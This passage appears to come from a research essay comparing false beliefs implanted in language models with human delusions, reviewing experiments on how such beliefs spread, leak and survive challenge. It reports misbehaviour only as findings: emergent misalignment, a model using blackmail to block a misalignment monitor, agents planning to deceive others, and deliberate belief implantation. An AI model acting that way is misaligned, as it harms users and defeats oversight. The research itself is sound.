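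The unaltered model's scores on the causal and Fermi questions cannot serve as the comparison. The judge decides only whether an answer fits the true description or the false one, and skips ambiguous answers. An answer about kitchen safety can fit the true description even if the model never used the 350°F figure. A fair control would use true facts that visibly change the answer when the model uses them. For instance, a day on Venus is longer than its year, and a model that uses this fact should plan a solar-powered station there differently from one that assumes a day like Earth's. Researchers could ask about the consequences of many such facts, choosing ones that appear in ordinary text about as often as the implanted claims and questions that take a similar number of steps.

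A second control would implant true facts by the same method as the false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on 20 true and 20 false claims, but they did so to study its activations. Asking such a model about the consequences of both kinds of claim would show whether the false ones fail to spread because they conflict with what the model had already learned. If the true claims stay just as isolated, the more likely cause is that synthetic documents are a poor way to teach anything. And if facts from ordinary training are equally isolated, a model that answers 450°F but budgets for 350°F is handling the falsehood the same way it handles everything else it has learned.

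## Does an implanted falsehood disturb beliefs it has no bearing on?

An implanted falsehood can change a model's other beliefs in two ways. The model may draw inferences from it. From a falsehood about baking temperature, it might infer that bakeries need to replace their ovens more often. The training that implanted the falsehood may also upset beliefs that have no logical connection with it. A model trained on documents about cakes might become less sure that the Great Wall is in China. Either effect can happen without the other. An edited model that still assumes 350°F when budgeting for ovens has kept the false claim separate from its consequences, but it may have become worse at telling truth from falsehood on every subject. Such a model would be a poor match for a person with a monothematic delusion, whose other beliefs are unremarkable.

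### Mentioning the claim uninvited

The mildest disturbance is a stray mention. For example, the model with the false story about the ALS drug Relyvrio brought it up in career advice. Slocum and colleagues tested for such mentions with three sets of questions. For the Relyvrio claim, the first set stayed close to the subject, with questions such as how US regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases. The second set, which included the career question, was only distantly related. The third had nothing to do with the drug but contained words that might prompt the model to mention it. One of these questions asked for help with a novel about a drug salesperson and mentioned committees and votes. In the model's answer, a doctor whose sister has died of ALS reads the Relyvrio results.

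Like the masked marker and the web pages, training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 made mentions rarer, but it also weakened the belief. A mention counted even if the model gave the true account of the drug, so the test measures how readily a subject comes up, not whether the model believes anything about it. Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers told models that someone had recently finetuned them on false information and asked what it might be. They also asked the same question about true information. Models trained with plain SDF sometimes named the implanted subject, about equally often for both questions. If the models had been judging whether the claim was true, their answers should have differed between the two.

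The implanted subject also appears in the model's activations on unrelated text. Slocum and colleagues ran the original and finetuned versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 2,000 passages of ordinary web text and calculated the average difference between their activations. When they translated this difference into words, many concerned the implanted claim. When they added more of the difference to the finetuned model, it generated text resembling its training documents. These results again came from plain SDF, and the effect shrank when the training included more ordinary text. The closest human parallel is preoccupation, since a person can keep returning to a subject without forming new beliefs about it.

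### One new fact, many wrong answers

A newly learned fact can also appear in a model's answers to other questions. For *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. According to one text, people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of other training material. After training on the vermilion text, a model generated the claim that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

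Sun and colleagues call this priming, a term from psychology. They measure it by taking prompts on the same theme as the text, such as "The color of polluted water is", and averaging this ratio over them:

probability of the keyword after training / probability of the keyword before training

If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 on every prompt, the priming score is 100. The best predictor of the score was how improbable the keyword had been in its own text before training. Texts whose keyword had a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, and the others caused very little. This pattern held in three model families and appeared after only three exposures to a text. Priming mostly stayed within a theme, so the vermilion text had much less effect on questions about countries or jobs. Priming was also much weaker when the text was put in the prompt instead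 of used for training.

The texts ranged from plain truths through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words, and surprising truths could leak as well as surprising falsehoods. Surprise also seems to be a cause of the leakage, not just a sign of it. When the researchers rewrote the 48 texts that leaked most so that intermediate ideas led up to the keyword, the models still learned the original text, but the priming score fell by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in two other models. Discarding the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes cut the score in PaLM 2 by a median of 96 per cent, and the model still learned the text.

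Surprise may not be the whole explanation. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that facts conflicting with a model's knowledge caused more priming than mundane or jumbled facts did. Jumbled text is presumably surprising too. In the paper's example, a model learned that mammals appeared 79 million years ago and then used 79 for their running speed and DNA content.

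An edited model's answers could also match the cake claim without any inference if the number 450 leaks into unrelated answers. If the model recommends 450°F for a casserole, asking it for quantities unrelated to heat, such as the number of pages in a cookbook, would help to show whether the number has leaked. Leakage may be smaller after SDF than in the experiments with a single repeated text, because thousands of varied documents give the model many intermediate steps towards the claim.

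### Plain truths and plain falsehoods

Leakage affects particular words and numbers, but an implanted falsehood could also weaken a model's general distinction between truth and falsehood. The probe study that implanted the cake, dwarf planet and mathematics claims in two Llama 3 models also tested this, using 40 simple statements such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". The table gives the probe's average readings in the 8B model, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Some gaps are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

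| Training of the 8B model | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False claim about cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False claim about a dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False claim about mathematics | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Factually neutral dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Truthful assistant dialogues | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary mathematics | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

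All three false claims narrowed the gap, and two of the three controls did not. The researcher concluded that false facts specifically make truth and falsehood harder to separate. The third control, ordinary mathematics, is a serious problem for that conclusion because it contained no deliberate falsehoods but narrowed the gap more than the cake claim did. The researcher suggests that a change of subject matter can also alter how a model represents truth. If so, tens of thousands of documents about one imaginary discovery could narrow the gap because of their subject matter rather than their falsehood.

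The amount of training also differed. The cake claim had 40,000 documents, the dwarf planet claim 60,000 and the mathematics claim 80,000, and the gap fell more for claims with more documents. Each control had 80,000 examples, so the fairest comparison is between the false mathematics claim, which lowered the gap by 0.21, and the ordinary mathematics, which lowered it by 0.13. By that comparison, falsehood accounts for at most 0.08 of the drop, and some or all of that may come from other differences between the two sets of text.

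The disturbance also differed between the two models. In the 8B model, the readings for true statements fell and those for false statements barely moved. In the smaller 3B model, the readings for true statements stayed high, while those for false statements rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. If accepting one falsehood had a characteristic effect on other beliefs, we would expect the readings to shift in the same direction in both models. The readings for true and false statements remained far apart in every case, and nothing here suggests that the models would start to get simple questions wrong.

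A better control would use the same number of synthetic documents, written in the same style, but stating obscure truths. If these documents narrowed the gap just as much, the falsehood would not be the cause.

### Real things and invented things

Another test asks a model which things exist. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, start the model's answer for it, as in "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is", and compare the probabilities of the two possible next words:

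p = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

They average p over several wordings and system prompts. Separation is the average p for real things minus the average p for fictional ones, so it is 1 for a model that always tells them apart and 0 for one that cannot. Nutter and colleagues call a loss of separation "reality drift".

Sutradhar and Roger used a version of this test on their Qwen3-8B models. They paired each of 24 invented names with a real thing of the same type, such as the invented mineral orrenite with the real mineral olivine. The invented names had not appeared in the models' training.

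| Model | p for real things | p for invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary SDF on one claim (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The SDF models became more likely to accept unfamiliar names as real, although on average they still leaned towards "fictional". They were no less likely to treat real things as real. They also recognised famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, almost as well as before, with separation falling only from 0.992 to 0.925.

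The prompt-conditioned model did better, but the comparison favored it. The system prompts in this test contained no claim, so the model had no implanted falsehood, whereas each SDF model has one permanently in its weights. A fairer test would put a false claim in the tag and then ask about orrenite. The small loss occurred even though the model had no implanted claim, so some of the drift seems to come from the training and not from currently holding a falsehood.

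Nutter and colleagues found a larger effect in Qwen3-14B. Most of their experiments used documents about an imaginary AI company whose assistant has an unusual trait, such as a concern for animal welfare. After this training, the average p for invented names rose from about 0.06 to about 0.6. The model also gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent.

The Harry Potter figure is probably overstated. For some wordings, "real" and "fictional" together had less than 5 per cent of the next-word probability, so p was a ratio of two very small numbers. The researchers therefore also let the models write replies and had another model judge them. Judged this way, the trained models treated famous fictional things as real in 30 per cent of the replies that gave a verdict, compared with 53 per cent by the original method. The two methods agreed closely for invented names,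 at 58 and 60 per cent.

The drift was smaller in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far larger model with 284 billion parameters. Its p for invented names rose from 0.06 to 0.15, and its p for famous fiction hardly changed. Size may not be the reason, because the researchers had not tuned the training for this model, and the training also implanted belief in the imaginary company less fully.

### Belief without the drift

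If believing a falsehood caused the drift, any method that implanted the belief equally well should cause about as much drift. Nutter and colleagues tested a method they call grafting, which trains the raw text predictor that the company made the assistant from, then adds the resulting weight changes to the assistant. Ordinary SDF trains the finished assistant instead.

They tried both methods on five false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The table shows the averages on a scale of 0 to 100. "Partly trained" is the earliest saved version of the SDF model that matched the grafted model's belief on open-ended questions.

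| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the claims | Separation of real and invented |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9.8 | 87.3 |
| SDF, partly trained | 84.2 | 60.3 |
| SDF, fully trained | 92.8 | 67.4 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 80.5 |

At nearly equal levels of belief, the grafted model lost 7 points of separation and the SDF model lost 27. Between the partly and fully trained versions, belief rose by about 9 points and separation recovered by 7. If the belief itself caused the loss of separation, separation should have kept falling as belief rose.

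Two other results support this. Adding the masked marker to the documents about the imaginary company reduced p for invented names from 0.59 to 0.28, though the models also showed the intended trait less strongly. The researchers also trained a model on such documents before training it as an assistant. It accepted the imaginary company almost completely, but its p for invented names was only 0.05 higher than in a control model, so a model can accept a falsehood and keep nearly all of its ability to recognise inventions. The later assistant training may have repaired the damage or prevented it, but the experiment does not show which.

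### When narrow training changes a model's character

Training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behavior on unrelated ones. Jose and Stastny describe an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who finetuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

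That experiment doesn't clearly involve a false belief, because insecure code makes no claim about the world, although the model does keep something from the user. Nutter and colleagues reproduced the effect with two other kinds of training conversation. Qwen3-14B gave misaligned answers to eight harmless questions 15 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice, and 17 per cent of the time after training on risky financial advice. Bad medical advice does contain falsehoods, but financial advice can be reckless without stating anything false, and it had at least as large an effect. All three data sets do, however, train the model to harm the user.

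SDF documents normally contain no such practice, because they are not conversations. When Nutter and colleagues built their own assistant, they also trained a version of it on the animal welfare documents and ran the same misalignment test. This version gave misaligned answers 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for the control.

Claims about a model's own conduct may be an exception. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the model behaved worse on one of their tests even before any later training. In that test, the model learns that a system for detecting misaligned thoughts is about to go into use, and it has information it could use as blackmail to stop this. Its behavior did not worsen on the other tests. Jose and Stastny suggest that the model may see the belief itself as a bad one to hold. If so, the effect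 would be closer to an inference about what kind of assistant it is than to random damage, and a false claim about cakes would not cause it.

### A growing delusion or general damage?

People elaborate a delusion when its content gives them reasons for further beliefs or fears. A woman who believes a double has replaced her husband has a reason to fear the double, since an impostor may well mean harm. The claim that Ed Sheeran won a gold medal gives no such reason to change a belief about whether orrenite exists, so the drift does not look like elaboration.

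Some of these models are better described as generally impaired. In Nutter and colleagues' experiment on the five false claims, ordinary SDF cut scores on a set of graduate-level science questions from 62 to 30 per cent. The models' preferences also became less definite, falling on average from 65 to 31 on a scale where 0 is a coin toss between two options and 100 is a certain choice. The models also treated real things as less real than before, and invented things as more real. The training data included ordinary web text and conversations, so mixing these in does not reliably prevent the damage.

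But the 25 SDF models that Sutradhar and Roger tested did about as well as the original on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and they were as sure of real things as before. They had only become more credulous about unfamiliar names. They may have learned this directly from the synthetic documents, which often describe invented companies and people as real. A model trained on them could learn that a name it has never seen probably belongs to something that exists. Researchers could test this by leaving invented names out of the documents. Doing so should not make the claim much harder to implant, since Slocum and colleagues found that such names made no difference to how well implantation worked.

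The same question arises about patients with Capgras delusion. Most of the London patients had other delusions too, and researchers cannot tell from their records whether one delusion led to the others or a single illness produced them all. With an edited model, researchers could ask it to defend one of its new errors and check whether it cites the implanted claim. They could also train the model to give up the claim and then repeat the other tests. Errors that depend on the claim should disappear with it, while damage from the original training should remain.

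## Does an edited model act on an implanted falsehood?

A language model produces only text, but software can run code that the model writes or carry out its tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format to do something such as search a database or set a thermostat. An edited model acts on the cake claim if it puts 450°F into oven software, a recipe, a kitchen plan or advice without being asked how hot the oven should be.

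Acting on a claim overlaps with drawing its consequences, but a model could do one without the other. Answering a causal or Fermi question requires a conclusion, while a practical task requires producing something that works, with the claim as only one input. An edited model could reason well from a falsehood but not use it in practical tasks, like a patient who concludes that his wife is missing but does not look for her.

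### Ovens, recipes and trading programs

Slocum and colleagues tested this using "downstream tasks" with tools and realistic requirements. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with an example recipe. Prompted and SDF models usually used the falsehood in their output unless it was egregious, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

The SDF result is more surprising, since the training documents contain no tasks of this kind. In one published example, the implanted story is that an invented researcher, Elena Marconi, discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The user asks for help with a trading program that predicts badly around certain price levels. The SDF model cites Marconi's research in its plan and writes code around three Fibonacci ratios. The prompted model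 does much the same. The AlphaEdit model also proposes using Fibonacci levels, but only as one indicator among several, and it doesn't cite the invented research.

Real traders use Fibonacci levels too, so using the ratios doesn't by itself prove that the model believes the implanted falsehood. The task also revealed part of the story by mentioning that traders seemed to cluster their orders around certain percentages. Slocum and colleagues therefore told the judge to look for specific details that the model could not have got from the task, and to distinguish belief from going along with the task's assumptions.

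Because ambiguous results do not count, the scores measure the share of clear results that fit the falsehood rather than the truth. A model could therefore score well while seldom using the false claim. Suppose that a model completes 100 tasks, and that 30 results clearly fit the falsehood, 10 clearly fit the truth and 60 fit either. The model would score 75 per cent, although the falsehood had visibly shaped only 30 results.

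### Following a premise

If prompted models act on a falsehood about as readily as SDF models do, acting on a claim cannot be enough to count as believing it. An accountant can use a client's figures throughout a tax return while privately thinking they are wrong.

Sutradhar and Roger checked whether a model names the prompt as the source of a false claim. They gave their models eight practical tasks for each of 25 claims. For the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, one task was to plan an itinerary for a guidebook chapter on Canada's capital, allowing for climate, terrain and altitude. Their prompt-conditioned model, which they had trained to accept any claim placed in a tag in its prompt, cited the prompt far more often on these tasks than on causal and Fermi questions. Reinforcement learning against citing the prompt made it do so less often, but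 it still did worse than ordinary models trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF).

Sutradhar and Roger observe that the model sometimes treats the claim as an instruction, writing that "the provided facts state" something before using it. The model may do this more often in practical tasks because system prompts usually contain a job's requirements. Checking the prompt is therefore useful when planning a job, and the model may mistake the claim for one of those requirements.

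A premise applies only to the task it was given for, and an experiment by Slocum and colleagues shows a similar limit in models. They trained models on conversations in which the system prompt set out a false story, labelled it false and told the model to pretend it was true. Even after extensive training of this kind, the models no longer asserted the story when the researchers removed the system prompt.

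Citing a source is still an imperfect sign of disbelief. Someone who says "according to the timetable, the train leaves at six" normally believes that it does. For events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the prompt is its only source, so citing the prompt is accurate and doesn't show whether the model accepts the claim.

### Documents that changed opinions but not behaviour

Other researchers have found that training a model on documents can change what it says about a subject without changing how it does its work. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026), they finetuned one set of models on conversations expressing liberal or conservative opinions. They used SDF to train another set on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis.

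The documents shifted the models' sentiment on questions directly about these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks. The political conversations also had less effect on questions further from their subject, but they changed the models' behaviour on a task that tests for gender bias. The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences carries over to action more readily than training on facts in documents.

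The SDF half of this study looks like circumscription. However, it used information in documents while the other half used opinions in conversations, and the subjects and tasks also differed. The documents may not have contained falsehoods, since the researchers describe their content only as factual information, so conflict with what the models already knew probably does not explain the lack of effect.

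*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) similarly observes that finetuning in general seems to influence a chatbot's conversation well, but its effects tend not to carry over when the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal. It cites Wichers and colleagues (2025) for this.

### Reactions that changed behaviour

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on first-person reactions rather than facts or opinions. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about the self shape how a person reacts, copes and explains events. They chose six of these beliefs, in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable.

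For each belief, a language model wrote about 343 short replies in the voice of someone who held the belief but hardly ever named it. The replies answered questions such as "What went through your mind?" after an everyday event, such as a late bus. Words such as "incapable" appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of the replies. The researchers then trained ten models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time.

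To measure how far the belief had spread, the researchers used a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. Five kinds of item asked about things the training had not covered, such as how the person copes, what they notice and why they think an event happened. On these items, the models chose the reply matching the belief 16.7 per cent of the time before training, the rate expected by chance. Training raised this by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

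Choosing a reply on a questionnaire is closer to asserting a belief than to acting on it, so Wu and colleagues added tasks unrelated to the training. The models answered factual questions, first without and then with the option of saying "I don't know". Without that option, the models trained to think they were incapable got about as many right as those trained to think they were capable. With it, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often on questions that both groups had answered correctly. The belief was therefore false at least for those questions, and it kept the models from giving answers they could produce. The "incapable" models were also more likely to stop trying after being told that an answer was wrong.

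The comparison models were trained on the opposite belief, so some of the difference may come from the "capable" models becoming bolder. Models trained to believe they were worthless stated their own needs less often, as the theory predicts, but the belief that they were unlovable had no clear effect of its own. Confidence and several other measures depended only on whether the belief was negative or positive.

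During training, the system prompt also cast each model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. Removing this prompt or replacing it with a standard assistant prompt reduced the shift on the questionnaire to between 44 and 88 per cent of its former size, so the belief was weaker outside the training role but still present.

### Facts against values

One explanation for these results is that a fact changes what someone does only if it bears on a goal they have, whereas a political preference comes with its own goal. Slocum and colleagues' experiments count against the simpler explanation that values change behaviour and facts do not, because their models put facts from documents into oven code and trading programs. The user who wants oven software has already supplied the goal, and the cake claim provides a number the code needs. A report on conditions in chicken sheds gives no reason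 to change a dinner menu unless whoever plans the menu cares about chickens or is cooking for someone who does.

Sutradhar and Roger found a small result consistent with this. In a staged workplace scenario, telling a model that the deployment was real did not clearly change its behavior, but one of the four goals they tried in the system prompt did.

### Documents against first-person speech

It might also matter that the political opinions and everyday reactions were the model's own lines in a conversation, whereas SDF documents describe the world and aren't written in the model's voice. Wu and colleagues tested this by presenting the same sentences in four ways. The table gives the resulting shift, in percentage points, on the untrained parts of the questionnaire.

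| Presentation of the same sentences | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Thoughts of another person, Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own written thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Presenting the sentences as the model's own replies had the largest effect, and every other presentation had at least half that effect. Grammatical person does not explain the order, because the first-person thought record had a smaller effect than the report of Sam's thoughts. Wu and colleagues think the effect depends on whether the model produces the sentences as its own replies. This comparison used only the questionnaire, so presentation could have a larger or smaller effect on behaviour.

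For plain facts, training on conversations seems to have no advantage over training on documents. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on synthetic chats in which an assistant asserted the false claim. Training only on the assistant's side, as is usual, worked less well than SDF, and training on both sides worked about as well. How the claim was presented may therefore account for part of the gap in the ICML study, but it is unlikely to explain why documents had no effect on behaviour there.

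### Relevance to the choice

The strongest evidence that documents can change behaviour comes from claims about other people. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on sets of about 12,000 articles, reports and forum threads describing how people use AI assistants. The sets covered the same tasks but gave most users different motives, mainly to exploit others in the antisocial set and to help them in the prosocial set.

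The models then played a trust game, in which a player starts with $10 and sends any part of it to another person. The amount sent triples, and the recipient may return some or none of it. When the recipient had a record of exploiting ten earlier players, the prosocial models sent $4.30 on average and the antisocial models sent 8 cents. But the antisocial models sent $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so a general reluctance to send money does not explain their result. The antisocial models also attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other models.

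A belief about whether people can be trusted bears directly on how much to send them, which fits the idea that relevance is what matters. However, the belief doesn't explain all of the behaviour. When the other player was a user of AI assistants who had a record of generosity, the antisocial models sent $3.70 and the prosocial models $8.60, although both expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10. In a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the antisocial version sent a stranger $1.10 and the prosocial version sent $3.40, even though the antisocial version expected slightly more back.

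The antisocial models also helped more with malicious requests than the original model did, whereas a model that had only become suspicious of its users should have helped less. In a fishing simulation, five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month up to that limit. If each takes 10 tons a month, the stock lasts indefinitely. When one antisocial model fished with four unaltered ones, it took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, and all 15 groups ran out of fish within a year. In every run, its private notes from the first month contained a plan to mislead the others.

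The documents seem to have changed how the model itself behaves as well as what it expects of people. To check whether it was imitating badly behaved AI assistants in the documents, Kumar and colleagues removed descriptions of assistants' conduct, and the fisheries still collapsed. But the model could equally have been imitating the people in the documents, which the experiment doesn't rule out. An edited model can therefore behave consistently with a falsehood without acting on it, much as someone raised among cheats might become a cheat without first working out that cheating is common.

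Relevance is the explanation that fits most of the results, but nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would involve training a model on one set of documents and then varying only how much the claim matters to the task.

### A missing goal or a missing link?

A model that calls factory farming cruel and then writes a chicken recipe is doing what the user asked. This differs from the case of the patient who does not search for his missing wife, because he presumably wants her back, which makes his failure to act puzzling. To make the cases comparable, someone would have to give the model a goal that makes the belief relevant, such as planning a menu for a guest who avoids cruelly produced food. If the model then leaves out battery-farmed chicken, it had the belief all along and lacked only a reason to use it. If it includes the chicken, but calls battery farming cruel when asked in the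 same conversation, it is much more like the patient.

This explanation does not account for the AlphaEdit models' behavior. Oven software needs a temperature, so the models had the relevant goal, but they still mostly worked from the truth. The task probably did not produce the edited key, so a reminder of the claim might be enough to change the code. The patient needs no reminder of his claim, since he can say that his wife has been replaced and still go on sitting at the table.

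The egregious claims in SDF models are harder to classify. They influenced practical tasks less than other claims did, which fits Stone and Young's idea that people isolate a delusion to protect their other beliefs. But SDF also implants egregious claims less firmly. Only a comparison between egregious and plausible claims that the models assert equally often could show that something besides weak implantation keeps the models from acting on the egregious ones.

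Even a true belief and a relevant goal do not guarantee the right action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied an unedited model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a small maze to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They then calculated:

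belief–action gap = expected value of the best available move − expected value of the move it made

Both values depend on the model's estimated beliefs, so a mistaken belief does not by itself create a gap. Letting the model reason before moving reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. The 0.467 figure may be too high, because without reasoning the inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of unseen moves, and guessing among four directions would get 25 per cent right. But Okcu and colleagues describe three cases that do not depend on this estimate. In each, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

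Nobody had implanted the belief that there was a wall, and nothing suggests that it was isolated the way a delusion is. An edited model that answers 450°F but writes 350°F into its code may be making the same kind of slip. To check, one could again compare its performance on equally demanding tasks that depend on facts from its original training.

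## Does an implanted falsehood survive challenge, and is a faulty check on belief the reason?

A request for oven software gives an edited model no reason to doubt that cakes bake at 450°F. People with delusions often hear reasons for doubt from their families and doctors but keep the delusion. Researchers have similarly challenged edited models by arguing with them, warning them about their training and showing them contrary evidence. The results show how easily evidence can correct an implanted falsehood. They also help test whether the two-factor theory, which says delusions last because of a faulty check on belief, can explain the falsehoods that persist.

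### Warnings, criticism and debate

Slocum and colleagues asked open questions about each of their 24 claims, then asked again under three kinds of pressure:

- A system prompt warned the model that its latest finetuning had taught it something false, and told it to answer from common sense and first principles.
- The model read a passage stating the claim, learned that another model with some false beliefs had written it, and had to say exactly what was false before answering again.
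- A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions.

Most claims implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) held up well under challenge. The warning reduced belief only slightly, and the models usually failed to find the error in the passage unless the claim was one of the least plausible. In debate they mostly kept their position and often tried to persuade their opponent. The warning lowered belief substantially in prompted models, and many of them gave up the claim in debate. AlphaEdit models also scored badly, but the edit had often failed to implant the whole story, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of pressure.

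The difference shows in the false story about Kansas, in which voters passed an abortion amendment in 2022 by 52 per cent to 48. In reality, they rejected it. After the warning, the SDF model repeated the false result and the prompted model gave the true one. When asked to criticise the passage, the SDF model queried a detail about a six-week abortion ban, became confused by its own objection, and again concluded that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the error immediately. In debate, the prompted model first defended the story, then apologised and called its account "problematic", but never quite said that the amendment had failed.

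The published debate with the SDF model also shows that a belief can survive an argument without being seriously tested. The opponent never mentioned the real result. It argued that so narrow a victory could not have had immediate legal effects, but an amendment that passes narrowly still passes. That argument would have given a well-informed person who believed the false story no reason to change their mind.

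### Evidence that changes the answer

Slocum and colleagues also confronted models with real-world facts that conflict with the implanted claim. SDF models usually kept the claim and vaguely reconciled it with the facts, often saying that the matter required "a nuanced understanding".

Sutradhar and Roger report a more inventive answer from an OLMo 2 7B model, which they had trained with prompt-conditioned SDF to believe any claim placed in a tag in its prompt. The tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When they asked why Apple's own history places the founding in Cupertino in 1976, the model invented a 2006 rebranding that, it said, had led people to mistake Cupertino for the company's birthplace. Patients with Capgras delusion similarly point to small, nonexistent differences between the wife and the supposed impostor.

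A detailed account of the truth had much more effect than a contradiction. In another test, Slocum and colleagues made it appear that the model had searched the web and found a full description of the real world, several paragraphs long. This substantially reduced belief in the implanted claims. They then gave the unaltered model a search result that described the false world. Its beliefs also shifted considerably, even though it had originally treated the claims as false. For most types of claim, the unaltered model accepted the false account about as often as the SDF model accepted the true one.

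The source of the account also mattered. The same description had the least effect in a system prompt and the most as a web page. When a user presented it, the effect fell in between, and was greater the more authoritative the user sounded. By this measure, edited models do respond to evidence. An edited model may give up its claim after reading one thorough web page, whereas a man with a circumscribed delusion keeps it despite his wife's ring and the word of everyone he trusts.

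### Two rounds of push-back

Sutradhar and Roger used a shorter test in which the user gives no arguments. The user first asks whether a claim is accurate, then says it contradicts reliable sources and common knowledge. Finally, the user says authoritative references state the opposite and tells the model to correct itself. A conversation counts as a success only if the model endorses the claim at the start and still endorses it after both challenges.

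They ran this test four times on each of 80 false claims, with the claim in the tag. The original Qwen3-8B maintained the claim to the end in 0.6 per cent of conversations. After prompt-conditioned SDF, it did so in 47 per cent. Reinforcement learning against citing the prompt raised this to 55 per cent. Ordinary SDF models, each trained on a single claim, did so even more often in a similar test with 25 claims.

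A model fails this test if it gives in under pressure, but also if it calls the claim inaccurate in its first answer. The original model probably did the latter most of the time, so its score of 0.6 per cent does not show that it gave in. The trained models' scores are ambiguous too, because the user says only that sources disagree and offers no evidence. In one conversation, the model maintains three times that Netflix began in 1998 (the real year is 1997), but a model that correctly said 1997 should be just as firm. Without the same challenges to true claims, the test cannot distinguish stubbornness from a reasonable refusal to give in to someone who merely insists.

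### More time to think

A model might drop a falsehood if it had longer to detect the contradictions. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They implanted six claims: two egregious (including the cake claim), two subtle, and two about events before the knowledge cutoff. They instructed the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether the claim conflicted with other facts.

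The researchers lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways. They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps, asked for increasingly rigorous analysis, or told the model to think aloud for between five seconds and a full working day. They also fixed the number of reasoning tokens, cutting the reasoning off when it ran long and blocking the end-of-reasoning token when it ran short. None of these methods consistently reduced belief in the implanted falsehoods. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because beyond that the model only repeated itself.

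The model rarely switched between the true and false versions of a claim as it reasoned, doing so in at most 10 per cent of reasoning traces. When it did switch, it usually moved from false to true on egregious claims and from true to false on more plausible ones. In one trace about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training for reasoning does not reward models for criticising beliefs they hold firmly. If so, models trained to question themselves might reject falsehoods more often, and these results would not apply to them.

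Reasoning seems to be a greater threat to edits made directly in the weights. *CRANE* (2026) examines models that take in both images and text and reason before they answer. In one example, the model explicitly rejects the edited fact in its reasoning because of what the image shows. A common way of scoring edits misses this because it skips the reasoning, feeding the model the desired answer and measuring how well the model predicts it. An edit can therefore get a near-perfect score even if the model would reject the fact when reasoning freely.

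### The model that doubts its own law of gravity

One of the egregious claims is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which Newton supposedly published in 1687. Under this law, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force between them to an eighth, instead of the quarter given by the real inverse square law. Slocum and colleagues report that a model trained on this claim uses the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identifies it as false when asked to criticise a text that states it.

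This looks like the reverse of double bookkeeping. Bleuler's patients professed their delusions but ignored them in their work, whereas the gravity model uses the false law in its work but rejects it when asked to reflect. The patient who feared microwaves is a closer match, since that patient always had doubts but acted for long periods as if there were none. Schreber, the judge, kept his delusions about God out of worldly matters, while the gravity model gives both its answers on the same subject, depending only on the request.

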